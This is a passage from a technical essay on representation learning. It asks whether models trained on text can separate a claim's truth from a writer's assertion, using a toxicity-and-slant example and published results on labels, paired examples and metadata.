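Clusters can break the rotational symmetry too. In 2022 Kivva and co-authors studied factors drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clusters and a mixing function that is *piecewise affine*, meaning that it applies a linear transformation plus a shift within each region of its input. Many neural networks compute functions of this form. The density of a Gaussian mixture in any small region determines it everywhere, so a single piece of a one-to-one mixing function is enough to recover the whole Gaussian mixture up to an affine map.

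The step from (t, s) to (t + s, s) is itself an affine map, so the remaining ambiguity means that clusters alone cannot distinguish the truth from the assertion. A further assumption can separate them. Suppose the clusters are two kinds of source, laboratories and manufacturers, and toxicity and slant vary independently within each. Toxicity has variance 1 in both groups, while slant has variance 1 among laboratories and 4 among manufacturers. The false factors u and w are then uncorrelated among laboratories, but their covariance among manufacturers is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Only toxicity and slant, up to order and scale, are uncorrelated in both groups.

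So a learner can recover the truth without labels and without being told which source is which. This requires toxicity and slant to be independent within each group, an assumption that fails if manufacturers become more evasive when a compound is more dangerous. Clusters in real text may also reflect topic, genre or the side a writer takes. Those that reflect the writer's side track what was said rather than what is true.

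The results on isometry, orthogonality and clusters all require that different factor values produce different observations. The ten-feature text meets this requirement by design, but actual statements often do not. A laboratory that misreads an assay may publish the same sentence as one that reads a positive result correctly, and no choice of axes can distinguish the two cases from that sentence.

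*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats orthogonality as one of a family of conditions on how factors generate data. Its results do not depend on a particular distribution of the factors, and they cover part of the earlier work on sparsity, the assumption that each factor has few direct effects.

In the toxicity example, the factors that sparsity selects depend on which effects one counts. Counting links from factors to features of the text favors the assertion. If the factors are toxicity and slant, each of the nine measures of alarm needs two links and the tenth feature needs one, for a total of 19. Using assertion and slant instead takes only 10. Even if the factors must be independent and normal, u and w need 11, so the collapsed model is still sparser. The axes of a sparse model of a text align with whatever the most features track, which in reports about toxicity is likely to be the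 writer's claim.

Lachapelle and co-authors (2022) apply sparsity to change instead, assuming that each latent factor depends directly on only a few earlier factors or actions. Suppose someone replaces only the writer, and later only the compound. If the coordinates are toxicity and slant, each replacement changes one of them, for a total of two changes. Using assertion and slant raises the total to three, because a new writer changes both. Sparsity of change therefore favors the first pair, which separates truth from slant, but the learner has to see such replacements and know what stayed fixed, and a collection of unrelated texts doesn't provide that information.

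## Does the impossibility carry over to truth and assertion?

Theorem 1 concerns continuous, independent factors that the learner never sees. Truth and assertion meet none of these conditions, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. However, a similar, simpler ambiguity still arises when a single source makes one assertion per claim.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem applies only to factors that have a density, and a yes/no claim has none. There are only two one-to-one ways to recode a yes/no variable, leaving it alone or swapping its two values, so there is no infinite family of rotations.

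Without continuity, though, many of the positive results no longer apply either. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024) notes that much earlier work on identifiability requires continuous or even differentiable densities, so its techniques do not transfer directly to models with discrete factors. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) prove that a learner can recover a coarse, quantized version of each factor if the factors' density has suitable jumps, even when the factors depend on one another. Their proof assumes a smooth and reversible map from factors to observations, so the observation fully determines the factors. Statements don't meet this assumption, because a sentence about a substance's toxicity doesn't determine whether the substance is toxic.

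Truth and assertion are also dependent, but Khemakhem and colleagues show that dependence alone does not remove the ambiguity for continuous factors. Researchers in causal representation learning, which looks for hidden variables that influence one another, reach the same conclusion. Both *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) and *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) describe recovering independent factors as a strictly easier task that is already impossible in general. A method that handled every kind of dependence would also have to handle independence.

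Restricting the kind of dependence helps only partly. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024) assume linear mixing and additive Gaussian noise. They show that the data then determine the causal variables up to a transformation that respects the layers of the causal graph, and that no method can separate them further.

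The remaining mismatch is that the theorem assumes every factor is hidden, whereas here the learner can see one of the two variables. Anyone who reads "this compound is toxic" knows what the writer asserted. Although this seems to solve half the problem, it also lets the learner fit the text perfectly by modeling only what was asserted, without representing whether the compound is toxic.

Theorem 1 therefore does not apply as stated. This leaves open whether text reveals the truth, because separating truth from assertion could still be impossible when the theorem's conditions are not met.

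### One source, three models

Suppose that 30 percent of claims are true and that a single source calls each claim either true or false. The source is right 90 percent of the time, both for true claims and for false ones. It correctly calls 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent of all claims true and wrongly calls 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 percent true, for a total of 34 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is true, given that the source calls it true, is 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

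A learner given only the assertions could also learn either of two rival models. In the *mirror model*, 70 percent of claims are true and the source is right only 10 percent of the time. In the *collapsed model*, "true" means "asserted by the source", so 34 percent of claims are true and the source is always right.

| Model | Claims that are true | Source is right | Source asserts "true" | Probability of truth after "true" | Probability of truth after "false" |
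|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 90% | 34% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Mirror | 70% | 10% | 34% | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Collapsed | 34% | 100% | 34% | 1 | 0 |

If the claims are unrelated, all three models assign the same probability, 0.34ᵏ × 0.66ⁿ⁻ᵏ, to a record of n assertions, k of them "true". A longer record therefore doesn't help the learner tell the models apart. Theorem 1 needed at least two factors to produce its ambiguity, but one hidden variable is enough here because the learner doesn't know how often the source errs.

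Epidemiologists face the same arithmetic when they estimate how common a disease is from imperfect records. Laliberté, Joseph and Gold (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, examine estimates of schizophrenia based on Quebec's health-insurance data. Let P be the share of people with a recorded diagnosis, S the chance that a patient has one (the record's sensitivity), and C the chance that a healthy person has none (its specificity). The true prevalence is then

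π = (P + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

With P = 0.34 and S = C = 0.9, this gives back the 30 percent of the original model. A single yes/no record supplies one known quantity, P, for three unknowns, so the researcher needs information from outside the data. The earlier Quebec studies treated the diagnoses as correct, which is the collapsed model with S = C = 1. The error can be large when a condition is rare. If 1 percent of people have the diagnosis on record, but the record misses a tenth of patients and wrongly includes one healthy person in 200, the true prevalence is about 0.56 percent.

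There is a separate literature on the mirror model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) treats the correct verdict on an item as a latent variable and a language model's ratings as noisy measurements of it. In the paper's notation, θ is the share of positive items, ε₀ is the rate at which the rater accepts negative items, and ε₁ is the rate at which it rejects positive ones. Replacing (θ, ε₀, ε₁) with (1 − θ, 1 − ε₁, 1 − ε₀) leaves the distribution of ratings unchanged. For the source above, this replacement turns (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.7, 0.9, 0.9), which is the mirror model.

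Statisticians call this *label switching* and usually remove it with a constraint. According to *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023), such constraints work only if the analyst chooses them carefully. For example, the manufacturer in the chemical example calls only 20 percent of toxic compounds toxic, so a constraint that sources must be right more than half the time about each kind of compound would exclude the correct description of the manufacturer. Zhang and Martinez require only that the two error rates add up to less than 1, so that the rater accepts positive items more often than negative ones. The manufacturer meets this requirement, since 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82. So did the smallest language model in their experiments, which accepted 79 percent of the wrong answers it judged.

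With only one source, even a well-chosen constraint rules out very little. Suppose the learner knows that the source is equally reliable on true and false claims and is right more often than not. If q is the source's accuracy, any q from 0.66 to 1 fits the record if the share of true claims is (q − 0.66) / (2q − 1). For example, a source that is right 70 percent of the time fits if 10 percent of claims are true. The probability that a claim is true when the source calls it true is then 0.07 / 0.34 = 0.21, the same as in the mirror model. That probability rises from 0 to 1 as q rises from 0.66 to 1, so the constraint excludes the mirror model but doesn't narrow the range of possible probabilities.

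### What it means to represent the truth

When people ask whether a model represents the truth, they may be asking whether it has a separate variable for truth, whether the data determine the values of that variable, or whether the variable labeled "true" is the right one. A model can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

The collapsed model has no separate variable for truth. A designer can require one, as Bengio and colleagues do by pairing any record that somebody asserted x with a latent variable for whether x is true. This requirement alone doesn't stop the learner from making that variable a copy of the assertion.

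Existing language models can at least keep two values apart when a text supplies both. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is red. Capable models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world, an ability that appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters across five model families. Inside the networks, Steele and colleagues found that both kinds of value occupy the same sort of slot, which has no marker for belief or reality, and that a separate mechanism selects the value the question calls for. A model can therefore answer both questions correctly without a distinct component for truth. However, the text in this example states the cup's real color, whereas a reader of conflicting reports has to infer it.

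A model can have a separate, correctly labeled truth variable and still assign it the wrong values. One example is the model in which 10 percent of claims are true and the source is right 70 percent of the time. It separates truth from assertion and counts the source's word as evidence for a claim. It is wrong only about how strong that evidence is, and nothing in the record corrects the error.

The mirror model gets only the label wrong. Its variable carries exactly as much information about the claims as the original one does, and swapping "true" and "false" would recover the correct 0.79. Disentanglement theorists usually treat such a swap as harmless. Simon and colleagues, for example, accept a separate rescaling of each factor because it preserves the disentangled structure. It hardly matters whether a coordinate for a ball's position on a field increases to the left or to the right,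 but reversing the coordinate for truth makes every answer backwards. A method could therefore fully meet the field's standard and still leave this problem unsolved.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competence with language does not guarantee that a variable written in factual syntax denotes what it appears to denote. Its meaning has to come from its connections to the rest of the model.

### The case that the theorem is irrelevant

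A critic could accept this arithmetic but object that it has little to do with real text, because no one learns about the world from a single source that labels unrelated claims true or false. Real data have structure, people use the same language to describe facts and to make claims, and sources differ from one another. Each of these could make it possible to tell the models apart, but only if the data meet certain conditions.

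Structure is the broadest of the three. Claims about the world constrain one another. For example, a compound that destroys liver cells can hardly be harmless to the liver. Assertions are much less constrained, because two people can contradict each other and the records of what each said can both be correct. Bengio and colleagues see the constraints among factual claims as a further reason to expect factual variables to play a central part in explaining text.

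The critic would still have to show that the structure a learner exploits belongs to the facts and not to the statements. In the one-source example, several kinds of structure favor modeling the statements instead of the facts. The collapsed model is the simplest, since it needs one number (34 percent) and the original needs two. The data also fall into two sharp clusters, the claims the source affirmed and the claims it denied, although one might expect a yes/no truth to produce a similar pattern. A learner that favors simpler models will add a separate truth variable only if it improves predictions across many connected claims, because the variable makes the model more complicated.

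Simon and colleagues give a continuous counterpart of the collapsed model. If factors may depend on one another in any way, a learner can treat the observations themselves as the factors, with the identity, x = z, as the mixing function. This solution fits any data perfectly and satisfies the requirement of orthogonal influence, but it uncovers nothing. Their requirement that factors combine freely excludes such solutions, and a similar rule would exclude the collapsed model, in which no false claim is ever asserted. That rule would still allow a model in which the source is right 99.9 percent of the time, and that model gives an asserted claim a 0.998 probability of being true.

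The argument from language starts with words like "toxic", which is the same word in a measurement, a rumor and a denial. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single shared representation is the most efficient way to compress all these uses. A variable with a nonstandard meaning might fit part of the record, but they expect it to fit badly with the paraphrases, translations, entailments and measurements around the claim.

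Logic gives some grounds for rejecting the mirror model, which reverses the truth value of every statement. If two independent claims, A and B, each have a 0.3 probability of being true, "A and B" has a probability of 0.09. The mirror model gives each claim a probability of 0.7 and the conjunction 0.91, which is impossible because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its claims. A learner can therefore reject the mirror model if the meaning of "and" is fixed in advance. If that meaning is also open, the mirror model remains consistent when "and" is read as "or".

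The collapsed model passes the same test if the source is consistent and asserts "A and B" exactly when it asserts both claims. Bengio and colleagues recommend a better check, which is to ask paired questions that differ only in whether they concern a claim or somebody's assertion of it. Once the source has asserted a claim, the original model gives 0.79 to the claim and 1 to the assertion, so it passes. The collapsed model gives 1 to both and fails. But the model with the 70 percent source also passes, since it gives 0.21 to the claim and 1 to the assertion. The paired questions can show that the two variables differ, but not that the truth variable has the right values.

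The argument from language also works only if usage ties words to facts even where nobody has measured anything. A person who writes "it is true that this compound is safe" is usually just asserting that the compound is safe, so in ordinary text even the word "true" mostly reflects what people assert.

Differences between sources are the most promising of the three. If at least three sources judge each claim, their errors are independent, and each affirms true claims more often than false ones, the pattern of agreement determines both the share of true claims and every source's error rates. Ordinary training may lead language models to exploit such patterns. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows this with an artificial world where every subject has one correct attribute and every training text states the attributes of two subjects. Most texts give the correct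 attributes for both subjects, but a small share give random attributes for both. This imitates the tendency of speakers to be consistently more or less truthful. A model that can tell from the first statement whether the text is accurate will predict the second one better, so training on text alone rewards it for tracking truth internally.

Errors in this artificial world are random, so wrong statements about a subject rarely agree. Suppose instead that every inaccurate text gave the same wrong attribute for a given subject, as the followers of a shared doctrine might. The model would still benefit from a variable that separates the two kinds of text, but that variable would distinguish two coherent accounts. The text would give no indication of which account is true, apart from how often each appears. The critic would have to show that real sources agree because they have observed the same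 facts rather than because they have read one another.

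## Which labels and paired examples would separate the two?

The 2019 theorem concerns a learner that has only unrelated observations. Labels add information about the factors, and paired examples add information about what two observations have in common. The main studies of labels and paired examples use images, and none deals with speakers or statements. Their results can still apply to the toxicity example, because two texts can share a compound or a writer much as two photographs can share an object or a light source.

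### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties. A latent variable is *consistent* with a factor if fixing the variable also fixes the factor, even when other latent variables change. It is *restricted* to a factor if changing the variable alone changes no other factor. A latent variable with both properties disentangles the factor.

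Consistency also has a version for inference. Let x(t, s) be a text about a compound of toxicity t by a writer with slant s, and let e(x) be the value of the truth latent that a model infers from the text. The truth latent is consistent if

E[(e(x(t, s)) − e(x(t, s′)))²] = 0

where s and s′ are the slants of two randomly drawn writers. In other words, the inferred toxicity must not depend on who is writing. The collapsed latent u = (t + s)/√2 fails this test because it rises with the writer's alarmism. The definitions do not require independent factors, which suits toxicity and slant.

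Shu and colleagues prove several rules for combining the two properties:

- A group of latent variables is consistent with its factors exactly when all the remaining latent variables are restricted to theirs.
- If two groups are consistent, so are their union and their intersection. The same holds for restrictiveness.
- If every latent variable is consistent with its own factor, the whole representation is disentangled.

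The first rule holds because both halves mean that changing the remaining variables leaves the group's factors unchanged. The intersection rule for consistency also requires that it be possible to move between any two combinations of factor values by changing one group of factors at a time. That would be impossible if only laboratories wrote about toxic compounds and only manufacturers wrote about harmless ones.

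### What truth labels guarantee

Shu and colleagues analyze three kinds of supervision. In *restricted labeling*, each observation comes with the true values of some of its factors. In *match pairing*, the learner gets two observations and knows which factors they share. In *rank pairing*, it gets two observations and knows which has the higher value of some factor. They prove in Theorem 1 that each kind guarantees consistency for the factors it covers if the model reproduces the distribution of the observations together with the labels or pairs. The theorem assumes that every observation fully determines its factors.

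Labels for toxicity therefore produce a truth latent that tracks toxicity regardless of the writer. They do not guarantee restrictiveness, so changing the truth latent may also change the slant. For example, a rival model uses the latent variables t and t + s instead of t and s. Its first variable matches every toxicity label, and it can generate the same texts because subtracting the first variable from the second gives s.

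This rival infers a compound's toxicity from a text as well as the original does, but it wrongly predicts what the same writer would have said if the facts had been different. If a neutral writer (s = 0) is describing a compound of average toxicity (t = 0), the same writer would have made the compound sound very toxic had it been very toxic (t = 2). The rival raises its first variable to 2 and holds its second at 0, which implies a slant of −2. It therefore predicts that the writer would play down the danger and the compound would still sound average.

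Requiring independent latent variables excludes this rival, because t and t + s are correlated, but it does not help once slant has several parts. In Shu and colleagues' counterexample, the first factor is an angle and the other two give the position of a point on a disc. The rival model rotates the disc by that angle. Since the point is equally likely to be anywhere on the disc, the rotation changes no probabilities. If the angle stands for toxicity and the position for a writer's commercial stake and temperament, a change in toxicity alone could make the rival's variable for stake represent temperament instead.

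Labels for slant complete the separation. They make the second latent variable consistent with slant, which by the first rule restricts the truth latent to toxicity.

Shu and colleagues tested their theory on five image data sets with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce data that a second network cannot tell from real data. Full sets of paired examples, covering every factor, led to consistently high disentanglement. They also trained 864 models on Shapes3D with supervision that targeted only consistency or only restrictiveness, and the two properties were still strongly correlated. The supervision does not guarantee this correlation, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to the inductive bias of the networks. They suspect that it led other researchers to believe that labels for one factor are enough to disentangle it. Inductive bias may not help in the same way with text,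 where the bias of a variational autoencoder can favor the assertion, as the ten-feature example showed.

### Two writers on one compound, one writer on two

Paired examples can replace both sets of labels. Two texts by different writers about the same compound share the fact but differ in slant, while two texts by the same writer about different compounds share the slant but differ in the facts. By Theorem 1, the first kind of pair makes the truth latent consistent, and the second does the same for the slant latent. Using both kinds gives full disentanglement without measuring any compound's toxicity.

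In such data, the false factors u and w can be told apart from toxicity and slant. When two writers, with s = −0.8 and s = 0.5, describe the same compound with t = 1.2, t is the same for both texts, but u changes from 0.28 to 1.20 and w from 1.41 to 0.49. The truth latent must stay fixed across the two texts, so neither u nor w qualifies.

Pairs are also useful for checking a finished model. Shu and colleagues define a normalized consistency score, which divides the average squared difference between paired observations by the average for randomly chosen ones and subtracts the result from 1. For the rotated coordinate t cos θ + s sin θ, pairs that share a compound give a score of cos² θ, the square of the coordinate's correlation with toxicity. The true factor therefore scores 1, the assertion 0.5 and pure slant 0.

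Real pairs of texts may not have in common what they appear to. Two writers who discuss the same compound may have different doses in mind. A company may write frankly about a competitor's product and evasively about its own, so two texts by the same company need not have the same slant. A stable temperament is more likely to persist across texts than a commercial interest is.

### Pairs without annotations

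Match pairing requires someone to know which factors each pair shares. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, drop this requirement. In their model, the world draws d factors z and produces an observation x₁. It then redraws k of the factors, keeps the others, and produces x₂ with the same mixing function. The learner sees x₁ and x₂ but not S, the set of factors that stayed the same. Their Theorem 1 has these conditions:

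- The factors are continuous and independent, and the redrawn values come from the same distributions as the originals.
- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each observation determines all its factors.
- The number k is the same for every pair, and the learner knows it.
- For every factor i, two randomly drawn pairs have a positive probability that i is the only factor that both of them keep fixed, or P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0.
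- The learner has unlimited data.

Any model that meets these assumptions and reproduces the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ recovers the true factors, up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each.

With only toxicity and slant, k is 1 and the fourth condition means that both kinds of pair must occur. The pairs do not need to be labeled by kind. With more factors, the condition is harder to meet. Two texts on the same compound share its smell and price as well as its toxicity. If every pair that shares the toxicity also shares the smell, the truth latent may mix the two.

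One step of the published proof is that a single kind of pair separates the shared factors from the changed ones in both directions. This is too strong, because the rotating disc is a counterexample when two or more factors change together. The theorem doesn't depend on this step. Each kind of pair makes the factors it shares consistent, and the fourth condition and the intersection rule extend this consistency to each individual factor, which gives full disentanglement.

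Yes/no claims violate the first condition. If one compound in five is toxic, two randomly chosen compounds have the same toxicity status 68 percent of the time. Most pairs of texts by one writer would then share both the fact and the slant, but the theorem assumes that exactly one factor changes. Match pairing can handle such claims, since Shu and colleagues allow discrete factors, but it requires knowing what each pair shares.

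Locatello and colleagues also turn the idea into a practical method that does not require knowing k. A variational autoencoder encodes both images, and the method measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two resulting distributions for each latent variable. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences and treats every variable below the threshold as shared. For those variables, it replaces the two distributions with an average before the decoder rebuilds the images. The network can therefore store only one value for each shared variable and has to use the remaining variables for whatever differs between the images. The version called Ada-GVAE uses a simple average of the means and variances.

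They compared 6,000 models trained on pairs to 9,000 unsupervised models on five data sets, one of which contains real images of a robot arm. The table gives median scores when the number of changed factors varied from pair to pair. "Unsupervised" is the best median among six methods. DCI Disentanglement measures how exclusively each latent variable predicts a single factor.

| Data set | MIG, unsupervised | MIG, Ada-GVAE | DCI, unsupervised | DCI, Ada-GVAE |
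|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| SmallNORB | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cars3D | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Shapes3D | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The pairs usually helped, but Shapes3D was the only dataset where the result came close to full disentanglement on either score. Reconstruction error on the pairs tracked disentanglement, though, so Locatello and colleagues could choose good models without labels. No such signal had appeared in the unsupervised experiments.

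The method worked best when only one factor changed. As more factors changed, its results approached those of an ordinary β-VAE. Older methods that rely on annotated pairs did much worse when the annotation named one changed factor but others had changed too. An annotator makes this mistake by recording "same compound, different writer" when the second text also concerns a different dose. For text, a wrong label for what a pair shares could therefore be worse than no label.

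### How few labels are enough?

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four image data sets, with either 100 or 1,000 labeled examples. A hundred labels covered between 0.01 and 0.5 percent of the images.

The researchers used the labels in two ways. The first was to train many models without labels and keep the one that scored best on the labeled examples. The second was to add a term to the training objective that penalizes differences between the latent variables and the labels. Both worked, and with 100 labels the second did better in 70.5 percent of trials. Unlabeled data still helped, since on SmallNORB a network trained only on the labeled examples did worse than either method.

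They then made the labels less precise. Some had only five possible values, and others had a 10 percent chance of being random. Neither change made much difference. With 100 labels, training still beat selection in 64.8 percent of trials for the coarse labels and 67.5 percent for the noisy ones. When the labels covered only two factors, the two approaches did equally well with 100 labels, and training won 62.6 percent of trials with 1,000.

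The order of the label values mattered too. Training on labels lost its advantage when Locatello and colleagues shuffled that order, for example by putting "large" before "small" and "medium". Toxicity labels with more than two values should therefore be ordered grades.

These results are encouraging for truth labels only if the mistakes in the labels are random. Suppose we again choose among the coordinates t cos θ + s sin θ, taking the one that correlates best with the labels. Random mistakes lower every coordinate's correlation with the labels by the same proportion, so the true toxicity still correlates best. But if the labelers partly believe what they read, their labels follow t + bs for some positive b, and the best coordinate has tan θ = b. At b = 0.3, the angle is about 17 degrees and the coordinate's correlation with toxicity is still 0.96. At b = 1, the best coordinate is the assertion.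 More labels with the same bias would make the estimate of the angle more precise but would not correct it.

Locatello and colleagues recommend crowdsourcing as a cheap source of labels for images, where anyone can see what color an object is. But a crowd worker who reads a text about a compound sees only what the writer asserts about its toxicity, so their label for the truth latent would record the assertion. Truth labels have to come from someone who knows more about the compound than the text contains.

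### Which latent variable is the truth?

Even a perfectly disentangled model may leave it unclear which latent variable is toxicity and whether high values mean toxic or harmless. How much remains open depends on the supervision:

| Supervision | Example | Still open for the truth latent |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A chemist measures each compound's toxicity | Nothing |
| Rank pairs | A chemist records which of two compounds is more toxic | Scale |
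| Match pairs | Two texts are known to concern the same compound | Direction and scale |
| Pairs without annotations | Two texts share either a compound or a writer | Which variable it is, direction and scale |

Very little information can settle the first two points. Suppose a model has learned toxicity and slant from pairs without annotations. If we know that both texts in one pair are about the same compound, the variable that stays the same across them must be toxicity. If we also know that arsenic trioxide is more toxic than table salt, we can tell which end of that variable means more toxic. Saying how toxic a compound is, or where "toxic" begins, requires further labels at known points on the scale.

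The comparison has to be correct, because reversing it produces a continuous version of the mirror model, in which every dangerous compound looks harmless. The pairs do not reveal the mistake, since they fit equally well in both directions.

### Errors that all writers share

The larger difficulty is that pairs of texts on the same compound identify whatever the writers' claims have in common, which may not be the truth. Suppose every writer repeats the same error c about a compound, such as a misprint in the standard handbook. The assertion is then t + c + s. When one writer replaces another, only s changes, so t + c behaves exactly as a truth latent should.

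The consistency score does not detect the problem. If the shared error c is independent of toxicity t and has half its standard deviation, t + c has a correlation of only 0.89 with toxicity but a perfect consistency score of 1. Pairs of texts by one writer on two compounds don't help either, because they change t and c together. Even with both kinds of pair, the representation separates slant from common belief rather than from fact.

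More writers do not help if they share the same errors. If ten writers each misreport one compound in ten independently, all ten will be wrong about only one compound in ten billion, but if they all copy a handbook that is wrong about one in ten, they will all be wrong about one in ten. A shared interest has the same effect. When only manufacturers write about a compound, and all of them profit from it, their shared slant looks like a property of the compound.

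Some shared errors are less damaging. If all writers exaggerate the toxicity of every compound by the same amount, the latent variable still ranks the compounds correctly, and a few measurements are enough to correct the scale. An error that differs from compound to compound can change the ranking. If a laboratory tests 100 compounds and finds the handbook wrong about ten, the learner can use those results to estimate the handbook's error rate, but not to identify which untested entries are wrong.

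Texts by different writers on one compound share t and c, so it would help to add pairs that share t and s but not c. One writer's descriptions of the same compound before and after the handbook corrects its misprint form such a pair. By the intersection rule, latent variables consistent with both {t, c} and {t, s} are also consistent with t, which the sets have in common. Texts on the same compound by writers who rely on different handbooks could serve a similar purpose, because they share the fact but not the error.

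This works only if such pairs exist and if the texts determine t and c separately, as the theorem assumes. But a text that repeats a misprint usually contains no trace of the mistake. When two handbooks disagree about a compound's toxicity, the learner can tell from the disagreement alone that at least one is wrong, but not which. A laboratory can measure that compound's toxicity, and the result then serves as a truth label.

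## Can source information or interventions stand in for labels?

Knowing who wrote a text, or changing the writer's circumstances, can replace labels when the aim is to separate truth from slant. Neither method removes an error that all writers share unless the facts vary too. Source information is attractive because most text comes with an author, a venue and a date, while every toxicity test costs money.

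### Identification through an auxiliary variable

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, recover hidden factors with the help of an *auxiliary variable*, something the learner observes alongside the data, such as the time of recording. Khemakhem and colleagues built this idea into the *identifiable VAE*, a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on the auxiliary variable. If we call that variable m, for metadata, the prior is

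p(z | m) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(m)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(m))

Each factor zᵢ has k fixed functions Tᵢⱼ, its *sufficient statistics*, and k parameters λᵢⱼ that depend on the metadata. Qᵢ is fixed, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Distributions of this form belong to the *exponential family*. For a normally distributed factor, the statistics are z and z², so k = 2, and the parameters encode the mean and variance.

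The theorem has three main conditions:

- The n factors are independent of one another once m is known.
- The mixing function is one-to-one, and any noise is independent and simply adds to its output.
- There are nk + 1 values of m at which the parameters differ enough. If one value serves as the baseline, the nk differences from it must be linearly independent.

The data then determine the sufficient statistics up to an invertible linear transformation. If k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, the data determine the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Two normal factors, with two sufficient statistics each, need 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 values of m.

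The proof subtracts the log-probability of an observation under one value of m from its log-probability under another. This cancels the terms that describe the mixing function, however complicated it is, because they don't depend on m. The result is a linear equation in the sufficient statistics, and nk independent equations are enough to solve for them.

An exception is when the factors are normal and only their means change with m, because rotated factors then fit just as well as the true ones.

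In an experiment with five artificial factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, the identifiable VAE recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also built data in which a single feature was enough to identify the segment. On these data, an older method that learns by predicting the segment predicted it well but did not recover the factors. A model trained to recognize the sources of texts could likewise identify them from a cue such as the letterhead without recovering the underlying factors.

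*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that these theorems assume unlimited data and do not establish how much is enough. This matters for text because many authors write little. Text is also discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their result covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that identification is possible with discrete observations.

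### Author, venue and date

None of these papers is about truth and assertion, but we can check the theorem's conditions for that case. Let m be the source of a text, and let toxicity t and slant s be independent and normal within each source. If every source covers the same mix of compounds, only the distribution of slant varies by source. The two parameters for toxicity are then the same for every source, so every difference from the baseline has zeros in those two places. However many sources we add, at most two of the differences can be linearly independent, and the theorem requires four.

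The condition holds if the sources also differ in the facts they cover, as a journal about pesticides and a journal about sweeteners would. Besides a baseline source, it is enough to have one whose compounds are more toxic on average, one that covers a wider range of toxicity, one with a different average slant and one with more variable slant. But toxicity must not change in proportion to slant from source to source, as it would if journals about more dangerous compounds always employed correspondingly more alarmist writers.

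Failing the condition doesn't make the truth unrecoverable, because the theorem gives sufficient conditions. Suppose toxicity is standard normal for every source, while slant has variance 1 and a mean of 0 among laboratories and −1 among manufacturers. For any text x that determines both factors,

log p(x | manufacturer) − log p(x | laboratory) = −s − ½

The learner can therefore work out the slant of a text from how much more often one kind of source produces such texts. Given the slant, toxicity is the only smooth second factor, up to its sign, that is standard normal and independent of slant. But the learner must assume that toxicity has the same distribution in every source. Without this assumption, the false factors u and w from earlier fit equally well. Among manufacturers, their means shift to −0.71 and 0.71, but they remain normal and independent, which is the exception described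 above.

*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives a more general result. If the sources differ enough, a learner can separate the factors whose distribution is the same across sources from everything else, but it cannot tell those factors apart. If all sources make the same errors about the same mix of compounds, these factors include toxicity, the shared error c, and every other property of the compounds. So if only the slant varies with the metadata, the truth stays mixed with common belief, as it did with pairs of texts about the same compound.

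Separating t from c requires the distributions of both to change from source to source, and in different ways. If toxicity, shared error and slant are three normally distributed factors, the theorem requires seven sufficiently different sources. Dates may help because a new edition of the handbook changes the errors, and subject matter may help because it changes the facts.

A few labels make metadata more useful. *Latent Covariate Shift* (2022) combines variation across sources with labels that depend only on the content. The variation recovers the factors up to their order, and the labels identify which of them are content. In the chemical example, toxicity measurements would identify the truth latent among the factors separated by the metadata.

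Venue information can also do harm, because an editor reads a text before deciding whether to publish it, whereas the author is fixed before the text exists. Suppose a newspaper receives reports in which toxicity t and slant s are independent, but prints only the more alarming half, those with t + s > 0. Among the printed reports, t and s have a correlation of about −0.47, because a report about a fairly harmless compound is printed only if its writer exaggerates. The theorem's first condition therefore fails for t and s.

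It holds for the false factors instead, because the newspaper's rule depends only on u, the rescaled assertion, so u and w stay independent after the selection. If venues differ only in how alarming they like their reports to be, the assertion varies by venue while w stays stable. A learner that treats the stable factor as the truth would choose w, which is high whenever a source plays down the danger of a toxic compound. Metadata about where a text appeared can therefore favor collapse, and a designer has to know whether a source shapes what writers say or selects from what they have already said.

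### Content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study a common way of training image models, in which the learner sees two altered versions of the same picture and has to represent them alike. They divide the latent variables into *content*, which is the same in both versions, and *style*, which may change. Style may depend on content, which suits a world where firms with dangerous products are more evasive.

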